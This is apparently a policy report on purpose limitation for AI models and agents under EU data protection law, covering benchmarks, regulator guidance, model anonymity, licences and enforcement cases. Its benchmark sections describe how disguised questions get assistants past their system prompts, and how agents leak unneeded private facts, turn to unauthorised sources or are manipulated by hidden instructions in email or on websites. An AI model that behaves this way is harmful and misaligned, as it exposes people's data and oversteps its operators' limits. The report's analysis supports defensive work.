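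Fine-tuning worked very well on the kinds of request the model had learned to refuse, but no better than a plain instruction on other kinds. In other experiments, it did much better when the examples of refusals were more varied. So the developer still has to anticipate unwanted uses, but needs only a good sample of them, not a complete list. The classifier was the best at catching unfamiliar requests, but it refused almost a fifth of the requests it should have allowed.

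A larger test followed a year later. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, wrote system prompts for 21 assistants with narrow jobs, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. Each prompt described the job, listed permitted and forbidden behaviour, and gave examples. The researchers put three kinds of question to each assistant: questions that belonged to its job, 3,351 exam questions on unrelated subjects, and the same exam questions reworded to look like part of the job. A bank assistant might get a physics problem as it stands, and then again inside a story about a customer's account. These are some of the results in English:

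| Model | Job questions answered | Unrelated questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

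Lei and colleagues combine the columns into one score, the harmonic mean of the average of the two refusal rates and the share of job questions answered. An assistant that refuses everything or answers everything scores zero. GPT-5's two refusal rates average 80.9 percent and it answered 99.1 percent of the job questions, so it scores 89. But the single score can hide a serious weakness. Qwen-3 scores 78 even though it answered more than two thirds of the disguised questions.

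A short reminder after the user's message, telling the model to go back to the system prompt, often helped. It raised Llama's refusals of disguised questions from 4 to 85 percent and hardly affected its answers to questions that were part of its job. It also helped Mistral's model in English, but in Chinese it made the model refuse about 70 percent of the questions it should have answered. A company would have to test the reminder on its own model and in every language its customers use.

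Answering one disguised question can also make a model more likely to answer the next. In a test with a personnel assistant, Llama at first refused 69 percent of the disguised questions. After it answered one, it refused only 3 percent of those that followed in the same conversation.

The best models in this test were already good at staying on topic, and developers have released several generations since, so the figures are a poor guide to how well a current model would do. They do show that two models with the same instructions can behave very differently, so a deployer can't treat a well-written system prompt as proof that its assistant stays within its purpose. Lei and colleagues add that even a high score isn't enough, because further rewording got both GPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer a programming question outside the assistant's job.

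The test also measures whether a model stays on topic, which is different from whether it is used for its declared purpose. A bank assistant that solves a physics problem is off topic but harms nobody. A personnel manager who asks for a summary of each applicant's strengths may want to prepare for interviews or to decide whom to reject without an interview. The request is the same in both cases, and the model cannot distinguish them unless the manager truthfully gives the reason. Even a model that always follows its instructions could therefore be used to evade a ban on ranking applicants.

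### Do agents use only the data they need?

An agent can stay on topic and still misuse data. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, a shop and GitLab, a site where programmers review each other's code. Each task came with a chat or email thread containing the facts the agent needed and a sensitive fact it didn't need. In one task, the agent had to approve a colleague's code and leave a short comment. It did both, but also mentioned another colleague's upcoming absence, which had come up in the same chat.

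Most of the agents leaked private facts that the task didn't require in 12 to 46 percent of the tasks, depending on the model, even though nobody was trying to trick them. Having another language model remove unneeded facts beforehand was ineffective. A system prompt that explained data minimisation and had the agent reason about privacy step by step reduced the leaks considerably, with little harm to the agent's work. Zharmagambetov and colleagues also found that models did better when asked whether sharing a fact was appropriate than when they had to act, so a questionnaire about privacy is a poor test of an agent.

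The figures probably understate the problem for purpose limitation. The evaluators, mainly another language model, looked for the sensitive fact in what the agent typed or clicked. An agent that used the fact without revealing it, like the hospital's agent that reads psychiatric notes to guess which patients are at home, would have passed.

Results get worse when someone tries to trick the agent. *GapLeak* (November 2026) finds that agents that lack a piece of information may turn to more sensitive, unauthorised sources. A manipulated website can then get them to disclose what they have collected. Instructions to use as little data as possible prevented only some of the disclosures, and the agents completed fewer tasks. The study distinguishes between the data an agent is authorised to use and the data it can reach. An instruction changes only what the agent is authorised to use, so an operator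 who wants to be certain that it won't use a source has to cut off its access.

### What the ICO and the AEPD expect

Two supervisory authorities published advice on AI agents early in 2026. The British report, published in January, was the first by any data protection regulator on the subject, according to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, though it is not formal guidance. Its summary, the ICO's *Tech futures*, lists as a new risk that organisations will set purposes too broadly in order to accommodate open-ended tasks and general-purpose agents. A company that wants an agent to do whatever its staff need could give "supporting our employees" as the purpose, which would cover almost any use of data.

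The ICO's main chapter on risks, *Data protection and privacy risks*, applies the stage-by-stage approach to agents. It adds that an organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day. The people the ICO consulted disagreed about how strictly to limit access. Some wanted users to choose in advance what an agent may access for a particular purpose, and perhaps to allow more once it had proved reliable. Others preferred to give it broader access from the start, because an agent performs better with more context.

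The ICO notes that some AI agents have already acted in unexpected ways. It warns that future agents may seek out new personal information, or reuse information collected for a different purpose, without the developer having expected it. A controller is supposed to carry out the compatibility test before a new use begins, but an agent might start the new use halfway through a task, when nobody has decided on it or assessed it. The ICO still holds the organisation responsible. The organisation may not fully control what the agent does, but it decides whether to deploy the agent and how much risk to accept.

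Spain's authority, the AEPD, gives much more technical advice in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026). It treats an agent as a means of processing data, like an office assistant or an outside contractor, so using an agent is never a purpose in itself. The same agent may serve several processing activities with different purposes. Adding an agent to an existing activity may also introduce new purposes, so the controller has to review that activity again.

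The AEPD pays particular attention to memory, the stored information that an agent carries over from one task to the next. Suppose a company uses one agent for both customer complaints and marketing. If the agent uses the same memory for both, something a customer wrote in a complaint may influence the next advertisement she receives, even though nobody decided to use it that way. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, calls this risk "purpose drift".

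The remedy is to divide the memory by processing activity and, if necessary, by case and by user. Like purpose labels on a database, this works because the software can keep the complaint out of the marketing agent's context. The AEPD wants passwords separated in the same way, so that a password an employee supplied for one purpose isn't available to the agent for another. If every activity uses the same language model, the model's log can combine personal data from all of them. The AEPD therefore advises recording almost nothing in that log and keeping detailed logs separately for each activity.

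Even within a single task, different steps may need different data. Checking the spelling of an email doesn't require the recipient's name, while sending it requires the name but no analysis of the text. For each activity, the AEPD wants the controller to list the permitted tools and data sources, check the details the agent passes to each tool, and require a person's approval before payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

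The AEPD also recommends, as a minimum, a rule of thumb from computer security called the "rule of 2". An agent becomes dangerous if it handles unchecked outside content, has access to sensitive information, and can act without supervision, so the controller may allow any two of these together but not all three.

### A travel-booking agent with access to a mailbox

The AEPD gives the example of an agent that notices a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels and transport, makes the bookings and sends the employee an itinerary. Suppose the company declares the purpose as "arranging employees' business trips" and also connects the agent to the employee's mailbox, where it can find invitations and confirmations. The mailbox also contains a letter from a doctor, a colleague's complaint about a manager, and messages from strangers.

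This agent breaks the rule of 2 because a stranger's email might contain hidden instructions, the mailbox is full of sensitive information, and the agent can spend money. The company has to remove at least one of these three risks, and it can do so in many ways.

| Measure | Does it bind the agent? | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt limits the agent to messages about business trips | No, it only asks | The agent can open any message |
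| The company fine-tunes the model to decline other tasks | No, though it makes other tasks less likely | An unusual request may still succeed |
| A second model selects the messages about trips and passes on only those | Partly | The second model may select too much |
| The mail server gives the agent only a folder called "Travel" | Yes | A message in the folder may mention an illness as the reason for a cancelled flight |
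| The agent can connect only to approved booking sites and can send email only to the employee | Yes | It may put unnecessary details into a booking form |
| The booking tool accepts only a name, dates and a destination | Yes | The employee has to arrange special needs, such as wheelchair access, in person |
| The payment system requires the employee's approval for each purchase | Yes | The employee may approve without reading |
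| The company tells the agent to ignore what it remembers from earlier trips | No, it only asks | The information is still in the memory |
| The company switches off long-term memory | Yes | The booking sites and the logs still hold data |

The AEPD expressly distinguishes the measures in the two memory rows, switching off storage and sending the agent a message to disregard what it has stored. Approval depends on the person as well as the software. The payment system can stop a purchase until somebody clicks a button, but it can't make that person read the details. According to the AEPD, whoever supervises an agent needs the authority to overrule it, the right training, enough information and enough time, which an employee with 40 approvals waiting before lunch doesn't have.

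The binding measures make the agent less convenient. If it can open only the travel folder, it will miss an invitation that the employee forgot to move there. Instead of opening the whole mailbox to the agent, the company could have it ask the employee for missing details, such as the conference address. The AEPD similarly suggests that an agent checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list can ask the organiser about that employee instead of downloading everyone's names.

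Even with every binding measure in place, the agent holds travel data that could be used for other purposes. A manager might ask it which employees often travel to the city where a competitor has its head office, hoping to learn who is looking for a new job. The travel folder, the approved sites and the booking form don't prevent this, because the agent can answer from data it needs for its work. The instruction to handle only business trips may not help much either, since the question is about business trips. The company could prevent this by storing each employee's data separately and letting employees ask the agent only about their own trips.

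## Does the limit follow a model that changes hands?

Someone who copies the weights of the travel agent's model doesn't get the filters, restricted folder or approval step that the company set up, so only law or a contract can bind the new holder to a purpose limit. The GDPR can do this only while there are personal data to protect, and authorities disagree about whether a trained model contains any.

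### When a model counts as anonymous

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB held that one can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Some models clearly aren't, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate that person's voice. For other models, an authority has to consider the risk that someone could extract personal data directly from the weights and the risk that someone could obtain them, even by accident, by asking the model questions. For the model to count as anonymous, the likelihood of each must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, given all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

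A filter that removes phone numbers from a chatbot's answers makes them harder to get through the chatbot, but someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. An authority may therefore demand stronger proof for a model that anyone can download than for one that only a company's employees can access.

The developer has to supply the proof. The EDPB suggests records of how the developer chose and filtered its sources, which training methods it used to limit memorisation, and how the model performed in tests against known attacks. Passing these tests shows only that the model resists those attacks. If the authority finds the records unconvincing, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

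In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues count 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might" in the EDPB's opinion. They also point out that its anonymity test causes problems for any model that answers questions about public figures. A general-purpose model that names the French president gives out personal data that were almost certainly in its training text. If the test is read strictly, hardly any leading language model would count as anonymous.

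### Hamburg's argument from word fragments

Five months before the EDPB's opinion, the data protection authority (DPA) of the German city-state of Hamburg reached the opposite conclusion. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), argues that language models store no personal data. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view of AI models in 2023, comparing them to a statistical report.

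Hamburg's argument starts with how a model handles text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". In training, the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", but this is a fact about German, not about Mia Müller. If the model later writes that Mia Müller has lied, it has composed a new sentence from fragments rather than looked up a record. Under the case law, information is personal only if it relates to a particular person, and in Hamburg's view neither the fragments nor the model's weights do.

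This doesn't show that a model contains no personal data. The individual letters in a text file don't relate to anybody either, but the file can still contain personal data because a reader can recover the sentences. The EDPB therefore asks what information someone can extract from a model, whatever form that information takes inside it.

Hamburg's second argument for this case was that attacks to extract training text were too laborious to count as reasonably likely, and might be illegal. It accepted that such attacks had worked on some models, particularly fine-tuned ones. Researchers had reported spending only 200 dollars on one attack. Hamburg replied that this paid for 25 million queries but not for the expertise, the time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text needed to confirm that the output came from the training data. That is a fair point about large-scale extraction, but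 it is weaker for an individual, who doesn't need nine terabytes of text to recognise her own unlisted address in an answer.

*Language models with and without personal data*, by the law firm VISCHER, takes a position between the two authorities. It treats the prompt as the means of identifying someone, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether anyone is reasonably likely to enter an identifying prompt in a given application. The same weights could then contain personal data in an open chatbot but not in a tool that accepts only a product number.

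### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) supported part of this idea in September 2025, in a case involving the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. The SRB had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español for their views on compensation, then passed some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that the SRB had not told them it would share their data with Deloitte.

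The CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025) sets out the main rulings in *EDPS v SRB*. Pseudonymised data are not personal data for everyone in every case. They may not be personal for a recipient that really can't identify the people. But the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on what the SRB knew when it collected the data, so it had to mention Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

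Applied to a model, this would mean that a developer can't omit a planned transfer from its privacy notice just because the buyer won't be able to identify anyone, since the developer's duties begin when it collects the data. The buyer's duties depend on whether it can identify people from the weights. If it can't, the weights are anonymous to it, and it has no purpose to state under the GDPR until it handles other personal data.

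The judges added the qualification, quoted in PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers*, that data count as personal for a transfer if one can't rule out that a later recipient has reasonable means of identifying people. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026, add that the data then also become personal, indirectly, for the organisation that passes them on. This matters most for open-weight models, because a developer that publishes weights can't know who will download them and so would have to show that practically nobody can extract personal data.

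The draft also weakens Hamburg's argument from effort. The board expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, and it warns against assuming that someone won't try because they have no motive. It accepts that a legal ban may make an attack unlikely, unless there is evidence that people ignore the ban. If attacks become easier, data that were once anonymous can become personal again. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

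The draft favours developers on another point. When an insurer applies the hospital's voice model to a caller, the prediction is personal data about the caller, but this doesn't make the model personal data. The board gives a similar example of a bank that uses anonymised records of old loans to assess a new applicant.

The board proposes a comparison to separate such general knowledge from information about a particular person. Let D be the original data and D′ the same data without one patient's records. Someone produces one result from D and another from D′, and uses each to infer something about that patient. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge about people in general. If it works only with D, the result from D contains information about that patient. A hospital could run this test on a small voice model by retraining it for a sample of patients, but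 retraining a large language model for each person would be far too expensive.

### If the model was trained unlawfully

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB also considers what happens in three scenarios where a developer had no legal ground for training on personal data. None of them deals with a breach of purpose limitation as such, so the consequences for a stated purpose have to be inferred.

Suppose the broadband company had no valid legal ground when it fine-tuned its support assistant on the transcripts it had collected for customer service.

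| What happens next | Does the original purpose still matter? | What must the user of the model do? |
|---|---|---|
| The company uses the assistant itself, and the weights still contain customers' data | Yes, it still limits what the company may do with those data | Justify the use, with the unlawful training counting against it |
| The company sells the assistant to a gas supplier, and the weights still contain the data | Yes, for the sale, which has to be compatible with it | State its own purpose and check how the model was trained |
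| The company anonymises the model before anyone uses it | No, because no personal data from the transcripts remain | Comply with the GDPR for any new personal data |

If the company uses the assistant itself, writing a new purpose for deployment doesn't remove the problem of unlawful training. If an authority orders the company to delete the unlawfully processed data, it can no longer use them in the assistant. Without such an order, whether the use is lawful depends largely on whether training and use are separate purposes, which the EDPB leaves to each case. A company that relies on its legitimate interests for the use must take into account that the training was unlawful and that customers may not have expected either the training or the use.

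The gas supplier is responsible for its own processing. It has to find out where the training data came from, whether they had leaked, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The higher the risk to the people in the data, the more thorough this check has to be. A declaration under the AI Act that a high-risk system complies with data protection law may help, but isn't conclusive. National law can add restrictions, as Italy's data protection code does by prohibiting the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

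Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* says such a check would take considerable effort. The gas supplier could ask the broadband company for its records, but a small business that downloads a model trained on millions of web pages can do little more than search for court rulings and read the developer's documentation. Jameson and colleagues read the opinion as requiring a buyer to satisfy itself that the model was not *obviously* developed unlawfully. That is much weaker protection than a duty to keep to the purpose for which the data were collected.

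If a company trains a model unlawfully but the model is truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR no longer applies to running it. The GDPR applies again when a customer types in a question with her name and address, but the unlawful training doesn't affect whether that new processing is lawful. Awkwardly, this company may have more freedom to sell its model than one that followed the rules but left some personal data in the weights. The authority can still act against the original training, and in a serious case it can order the company to erase the model. The company also has to prove that the model is anonymous.

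The Hamburg DPA holds that every language model is in this position from the start. It concludes that violations during training are the developer's responsibility alone and do not affect the lawfulness of using the model. A German employer could then deploy a downloaded language model without asking how its developer trained it. Under the EDPB's view, the employer would have to ask, unless somebody has shown that the model is anonymous.

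### If the model was passed on lawfully

Suppose a developer trains a model lawfully and then publishes or sells the weights. If the weights contain personal data, storing them is processing, so the recipient needs a purpose and a legal ground even before it uses the model. But under Hamburg's approach, an organisation can keep a language model on its server without the GDPR applying. Under both views, later fine-tuning on personal data needs a legal ground, and so does handling people's names in prompts and answers.

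The AI Act deals with a different question, whether a company that retrains a model becomes a model provider itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the rule of thumb is that a company becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its retraining takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Its duties then cover only what it changed. For example, it would add details of its own training data to the existing documentation. If it can't find out how much computation the original took, it uses a third of the general thresholds of 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations.

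Few companies will come near this threshold. Engineers estimate training computation at about six operations for each weight and each token. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations,

and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. Now suppose a company fine-tunes the model on 20,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times. That is 60 million tokens and about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, more than 80,000 times too few.

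Yet this small amount of training might turn a general model into a tool for ranking applicants. The Commission's threshold is based on the amount of training, which has little to do with whether the model's purpose changes. The AI Act covers changes of purpose in its separate rules for systems, including Article 25.

### Licences that restrict use

A developer can attach conditions to the weights that neither law imposes. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) list forbidden uses and require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same restrictions. The RAIL licence for BLOOM, an open-weight language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, forbids fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, among other uses. Like other lists of excluded uses, this one leaves gaps. An employer that uses BLOOM to screen job applicants but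 has a manager approve each rejection would probably not violate the clause.

About 40,000 software and model repositories used these licences by the end of 2023, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff et al., 2024). The count includes developers who inherited the terms as well as those who chose them, and it doesn't measure how many users follow them. Other developers release their weights under open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which don't restrict purposes.

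The evidence on enforcement is much thinner, and no court appears to have ruled on such a clause in a model licence by the end of 2025. Meta's experience with Llama suggests why. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model for military use. Meta's terms prohibited this, and the company called the use unauthorised, but the researchers already had the weights and Meta had no technical means of taking them back. A few days later, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to US agencies and contractors working on defence, which shows that an owner can also waive a purpose limit in its own licence when it chooses.

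A licence can't do much to make a model anonymous. A developer might forbid users to extract personal data, but the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a ban by law. It says contract terms should only supplement technical measures, because the parties can change or ignore them. The AI Act also gives developers a reason to avoid some restrictions. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a research-only licence doesn't count as free and open-source, so the developer loses the Act's relief from documentation duties for open-source models.

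### One open-weight model from developer to employer

Suppose a French developer trains the model with 8 billion weights on scraped web pages and publishes it under a licence that forbids fully automated decisions about individuals. A software company in Munich downloads it and fine-tunes it on the 20,000 job applications from a recruitment agency. The applicants agreed that their applications could be used to train software for ranking candidates, and they could have refused without losing the agency's help. The company sells the fine-tuned model to a hotel chain, which runs it on its own computers to rank job applicants.

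| Step | Purpose under the GDPR | Purpose under the AI Act | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer scrapes and trains | Begins with the scraping | No single intended purpose | None yet |
| The developer publishes the weights | Publishing must fit the purpose if the weights contain personal data. If they don't, the purpose ends here for the model. | Still none | Begins |
| The company downloads the model | It needs its own purpose only if the weights contain personal data | None | Binds the company |
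| The company fine-tunes the model | A new purpose begins, limited to what the applicants agreed to | Far below the threshold for a new model provider | Still binds it |
| The company sells the ranking tool | The applicants' purpose limits the sale if their data are in the weights | Begins: ranking applicants, a high-risk use | The company must pass on the restriction |
| The hotel chain ranks applicants | Begins for each new application and ends when the chain deletes it | The chain must follow the instructions for use | Binds the chain through its contract |

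The AI Act's duties for the ranking tool will apply from December 2027. The GDPR's duties already apply, but only at the stages where personal data is processed. A blogger whose posts were among the scraped pages can hold the developer to its stated purpose. If the weights are anonymous, she has no claim against the Munich company or the hotel chain, even if she would have objected to her writing being used to help reject job applicants. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's purpose limitation for models is meant to fill this gap.

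The applicants are better protected, though partly for a technical reason. A model that is trained on a small set of applications in three passes may memorise details from them, and Hamburg itself accepted that attackers had extracted training text from fine-tuned models. The ranking tool could therefore fail to be anonymous even if the original model is. In that case, the company would be passing on applicants' data with the tool, and the hotel chain would need a purpose for holding the data. If the chain later used the tool to guess which of its own staff were likely to resign, it would have to justify this new use of both the applicants' and the employees' data.

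If the company removes the applicants' names and tests the tool well enough to show that it is anonymous, the applicants' agreement no longer limits what the hotel chain does with it. They agreed only to software for ranking candidates, but they could no longer object to the new use. The GDPR would still protect the staff, because the chain can't make a guess about them without processing their data.

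## Can authorities detect and punish a breach?

If the hotel chain used its ranking tool to guess which staff were about to resign, the staff would probably never know. An authority would find out only if somebody complained, leaked a document or accidentally revealed it during an inspection. Authorities have mostly acted against AI companies over things that outsiders could see, such as an announcement, a privacy notice or a fault reported in the news. The main cases that have reached a result were decided under rules other than purpose limitation.

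### Italy's fine against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. On 11 April the Garante suspended the ban and ordered other measures instead, including an information campaign in the Italian media.

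The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's appeal, lists the charges in its judgment. According to the Garante, OpenAI had not reported the March fault to it, could not prove that it had identified a legal ground before it began training, gave people inadequate information, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not run the campaign. The Garante did not charge OpenAI with breaching purpose limitation. The charge about the legal ground comes closest, because it concerned what OpenAI had decided about the data before using them.

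On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the fine without examining any of these charges. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cases that affect several countries. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It founded an Irish subsidiary four days after the fault. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings.

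The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that date, and it had sent the Irish authority its files on those that continued. The court disagreed. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion and held that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already made a final decision.

*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, calls this reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap when a new product launches. A company could release a product across Europe without an office there, wait to see who investigates, and then open a subsidiary in the country it prefers. The Irish authority can still take up the charges. PPC Land reports that other national authorities had passed their files on OpenAI to it, and that only Italy had continued to a decision.

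The Garante also fined Luka, the US company behind the companion chatbot Replika, 5 million euros in April 2025. That case likewise concerned the legal ground, the privacy notice and missing age checks.

### Meta's training on public posts

Meta wanted to train its language models on what adults in the EU had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan in June 2024 at the DPC's request, changed it, and announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead. On 12 May a German consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction, which the court refused 11 days later.

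Meta relied on its legitimate interest in developing and marketing a new AI product as its legal ground (Taylor Wessing, 2025). heise's *Urgent decision* reports that the judges saw no equally effective but less intrusive way to do this, because training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. They also counted in Meta's favour that it had informed users the year before and that users could object.

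The court found sensitive data more difficult. The judges thought the special ban on processing health data doesn't protect a public post about the writer's own illness, because the writer must know that anyone can read it. If the post is about someone else's illness, the court assumed, without being entirely sure, that the ban protects that person only once they ask for their data to be removed, according to heise's *Cologne ruling*.

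The outcome therefore depended on the legal ground and the rules for sensitive data. A challenge based on compatible use would have had some merit, because a person who announced a birth on Facebook ten years ago almost certainly did not do so to train a language model. Freshfields (2025), a law firm, finds the ruling convincing, but notes that the court applied the standards of injunction proceedings, in which judges examine the facts only briefly. The ruling is final in those proceedings. The parties can still bring a full case, but Meta would have finished training several models by the time anyone won it.

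### X and Grok

The social network X used its European users' posts to train Grok, a family of language models developed by the related company xAI. In the summer of 2024 the DPC asked the Irish High Court to prohibit this, the first time it had used its power to act urgently. X agreed to stop permanently and delete the datasets, according to Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report*.

This was quick and achieved more than the Italian fine did. But because X agreed to a commitment, no court ruled on whether the training was lawful. According to Simmons & Simmons, the commitment covered the datasets but not the models that X and xAI had already trained on them.

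In April 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) opened a full inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok. Its announcement (2025) mentioned lawfulness and transparency, and its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) adds purpose limitation. Of the cases described here, this is the most direct test of that principle on a general-purpose model. At the end of 2025, after several rounds of questions, the DPC was still gathering information.

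The DPC opened a second inquiry into X in February 2026, over sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok. That inquiry concerns the model's output, but in November 2026 the DPC returned to the issue of training. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), based on reporting by POLITICO, describes how X had trained models on information about other people gathered by its AI agent, Grok Bot. The DPC asked it to stop, and X confirmed that it had suspended the practice.

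Less than three weeks later, the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had committed not to train on private messages. It said that several of them had also made commitments on health data and other sensitive categories, and that talks on this were continuing. It imposed no fines. It promised to make sure the companies keep their word but did not explain how it would check.

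### Everalbum and the deletion of models

The best-known order to delete a model comes from the United States, which has no general rule on purpose limitation. It was made against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The company told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. But for most users the feature was on by default, and it couldn't be turned off until April 2019. Everalbum also extracted millions of face images from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition technology for business customers. It had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them.

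The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, charged Everalbum with deceiving its users. Under a 2021 settlement, the company had to delete photos from deactivated accounts, the face data of users who had not expressly consented, and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. It had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement but paid no fine.

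Everalbum turned the holiday pictures people had stored with it into a commercial product, which was a clear change of purpose. But the FTC based its case on broken promises. The case would have been weaker if Everalbum's notice had said from the start that the company might use photos to develop new products. Under the GDPR, such a vague notice would itself have been a problem.

The FTC has since ordered companies to delete algorithms in other cases, including one in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data. The remedy suited the Everalbum case because the company had collected the photos itself and built a narrow product from them, so it was fairly clear which models it had to delete.

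### Google's location data and other decisions of 2026

On 21 September 2026, the Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) fined Google 403 million euros over three features that record where people are. The case shows how an authority handles a complaint about purposes, although it did not concern AI training. The DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, said people may have been unaware that Google was using their location to influence them with advertisements or to infer their interests. In everyday language, that is a complaint about what the data were for, but the DPC based its findings on lawfulness, fairness, transparency, accountability and storage limits.

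There may be a practical reason for this. An authority can show that a notice is unclear just by reading it, but to show that a use is incompatible, it has to establish both the original and the new purpose and defend its weighing of five factors in court. If the easier charge supports the same fine, a sensible investigator will choose it. Companies then learn how to word their notices but learn little about which uses are prohibited.

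Two other actions concerned how AI companies get or use personal data. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent, PPC Land reports. The Garante's review of the past year (2026) describes a provisional limit on processing that it imposed on the company behind Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people. The problem was the app's purpose itself, which had been stated accurately enough.

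### Documents are easier to see than uses

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) does much of its work on AI before a product reaches the market. Its report describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which companies show the DPC what they are planning. In 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's risk assessment for ChatGPT Agent, which can compare flights or book a table, and then asked for a technical demonstration of the safeguards. LinkedIn agreed to train its models on less data from a shorter period and to filter out content from certain pages and groups, such as those of trade unions. Meta gave users longer notice and a simpler form for objecting.

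This supervision has probably changed more training runs than any fine. But in LinkedIn's and Meta's cases, the DPC stressed that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant. The supervision also depends heavily on what a company chooses to show the regulator. LinkedIn and Meta must each write their own report afterwards on how well their safeguards worked.

Even with formal powers, an authority may fail to detect a breach. During an inquiry into data transfers, TikTok told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) that staff in China could view European users' data remotely but that the data wasn't stored on servers there. In April 2025 it admitted that some of the data had been stored in China. TikTok had discovered this itself, and it told the DPC only after the DPC had sent its draft decision to the other European authorities. If a company can be wrong for years about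 where it stores data, an investigator will find it even harder to learn how its staff use that data.

Tracing what went into a model is even harder, because the weights contain no list of sources. An authority has to rely on the developer's records or test the model from outside. For example, it could open mailboxes in invented names, send messages between them that mention an invented address, connect the developer's agent to the mailboxes, and ask the developer's next model for the address. A correct answer would be strong evidence that the developer had trained on the messages, but a wrong answer would prove little, because a model seldom memorises something it has seen once and a filter might block the reply.

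Data also pass between companies with different purposes. X users publish posts for their followers, and xAI uses those posts as training text. Suppose the broadband company sold its transcripts to a dataset dealer, who sold them to a model developer. Each could show the authority a statement of its own purpose, but the breach would lie in the transfer from one to another. The authority would have to work out who decided what, and some of those involved might be abroad. The company behind Clothoff, for instance, is based in the British Virgin Islands.

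Authorities have found breaches by Clearview AI, a US company that built a face recognition database from photos on the web, but have struggled to end them. According to Slaughter and May, authorities in the UK and Europe had fined the company more than 90 million euros by mid-2025, and actions against it were still under way.

### Staff, money and time

The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and 29.12 million euros in funding for the year. With these resources, it supervises most of the large US technology companies for the whole EU, as well as every school, hospital and shop in Ireland. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before, partly because people now use AI to write complaints. It had 87 statutory inquiries open and issued ten final decisions, none of them on the training of a general-purpose model. Deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan told a conference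 in May that a quarter of the DPC's contacts with companies now concern AI (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

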